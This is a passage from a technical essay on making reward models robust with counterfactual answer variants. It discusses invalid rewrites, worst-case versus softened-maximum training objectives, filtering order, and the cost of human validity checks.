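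Newer models still often produce invalid variants. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had six language models modify medical questions just enough to change the right answer, and only 25.3% of 900 attempts were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded about 65% of the time, while the other five averaged about 17%. In 57% of the failures the answer hadn't changed, and in 26% the case had changed too much. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged does no harm as a twin, but a method like CROME's would label an equally good answer "worse".

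The benefits of training on such edits still vary by task. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits by language models generally improved robustness in classifying texts by topic but reduced it in English on the sentence task. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports larger gains from validated edits. On a test with edited reviews, a model trained on the original data scored 62.8. Adding edits based on a word list raised this only to 64.1 and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. Adding edits from a plain prompt raised the score to 68.7, and adding edits that had passed a validation step raised it to 74.6. The validated edits also came from a more constrained editing method, so validation may not explain the whole improvement.

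### Remedies and their cost in coverage

The most direct remedy is to check every variant and discard the invalid ones. In the toy example with ten variants per pair, a check that caught nine-tenths of the invalid variants would reduce the share of affected pairs from 9.6% to about 1%, and worst-case training would again give quality a weight of about 5.3. CROME checks only whether the intended attribute changed, which is the first requirement. It would be better to check the other three with separate questions, preferably using a model other than the rewriter. However, a strict checker also discards valid variants, probably not at random. The variants that differ most from the original are the hardest to verify and the most likely to expose a shortcut.

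Filtering by the reward model's errors, as in RRM and CROME, tends to keep the mislabelled pairs that a validity check should remove, because a good reward model's predictions differ from false labels and so count as errors. Srivastava and colleagues' filter keeps roughly one new pair in eight. If 1% of the new pairs had false labels and all of those passed, they would make up 8% of the remaining pairs. Validity should therefore be checked after filtering, when the false labels are more concentrated and there are fewer pairs to examine.

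A smaller neighbourhood, with fewer variants (as in the table above) or smaller changes, gives the rewriter fewer chances to make a mistake. Smaller changes are less likely to damage an answer, but they may also fail to have the intended effect. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models had to edit examples from an income dataset so that their own predictions would change. They succeeded 97% of the time when they could edit freely and 36% when they had to make the smallest sufficient change. *iFlip* (2026) raises the success rate by giving the rewriter repeated feedback, but requires more edits and much more computing time.

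Variants that change the input too little can also fail to remove the shortcut. In the toy scorer with a length weight $b$, the preferred answer is longer by 1. If the variants shorten it only enough to halve that difference, the smallest score gap for a positive $b$ is $1 + b/2$. The worst-case loss still falls as $b$ grows, so training keeps increasing $b$. Worst-case training lowers $b$ only if some variants make the preferred answer shorter than the other one.

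A softened maximum is a compromise between the average and the worst case. For $K$ variants with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, a common form is

$$\frac1\tau \log\Big(\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K e^{\tau \ell_k}\Big)$$

This approaches the average as $\tau$ approaches zero and the maximum as $\tau$ grows. The toy examples have simple solutions when $\tau = 1$, because $e^{\ell} = 1 + e^{-m}$ for a score gap $m$. The condition is $e^{3a/2} = 198$ for the neighbourhood with one invalid variant in 100, and $e^{2b} = 9$ for the earlier neighbourhood with one valid reversed variant in ten.

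| Objective | Length weight, one valid reversed variant in 10 (ideally 0) | Quality weight, one invalid variant in 100 (ideally high) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.57 | 5.35 |
| Softened maximum, $\tau = 1$ | 1.10 | 3.53 |
| Softened maximum, $\tau = 2$ | 0.86 | 2.56 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 |

With $\tau = 2$, the length weight is below 1, so the better answer wins even on the reversed pair, and the scorer still gives quality a substantial weight. That looks like a good compromise, though the best $\tau$ depends on how common each kind of variant is, which the developer usually doesn't know. Dropping the worst variant from each neighbourhood is cruder, because a high loss alone can't show whether the model or the label is wrong. It would completely solve the problem of the invalid variant, but in the other example it would discard the only variant that reveals the reliance on length.

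People can often tell whether a variant is valid, but having them check is expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 for each check of a pair of sentences. At that rate, checking four variants for each of 60,000 answers once would cost $36,000, while having a language model write them would cost about $48. Long answers also take more time to read than sentences. People also disagree about validity. In the study of flawed research papers, annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because it was unclear whether inserting a word like "significant" made a claim unsound.

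Worst-case training doesn't require people to check every variant, because only the variant of each input with the highest loss affects the model at each step. People could check just those variants, and training could use the one with the next-highest loss whenever they reject one. The first round would take 60,000 checks instead of 240,000, and more would be needed as the model changes and different variants have the highest loss.

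Checking a random sample costs even less and shows whether the maximum is safe to use. If people find no invalid variants among 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, but with ten variants per pair, invalid variants could still affect nearly a tenth of the pairs. To establish a rate below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 variants and find none invalid, which would cost $450 at the same price. If the sample contains more than a few invalid variants, a softened maximum or a plain average over roughly balanced variants is safer.
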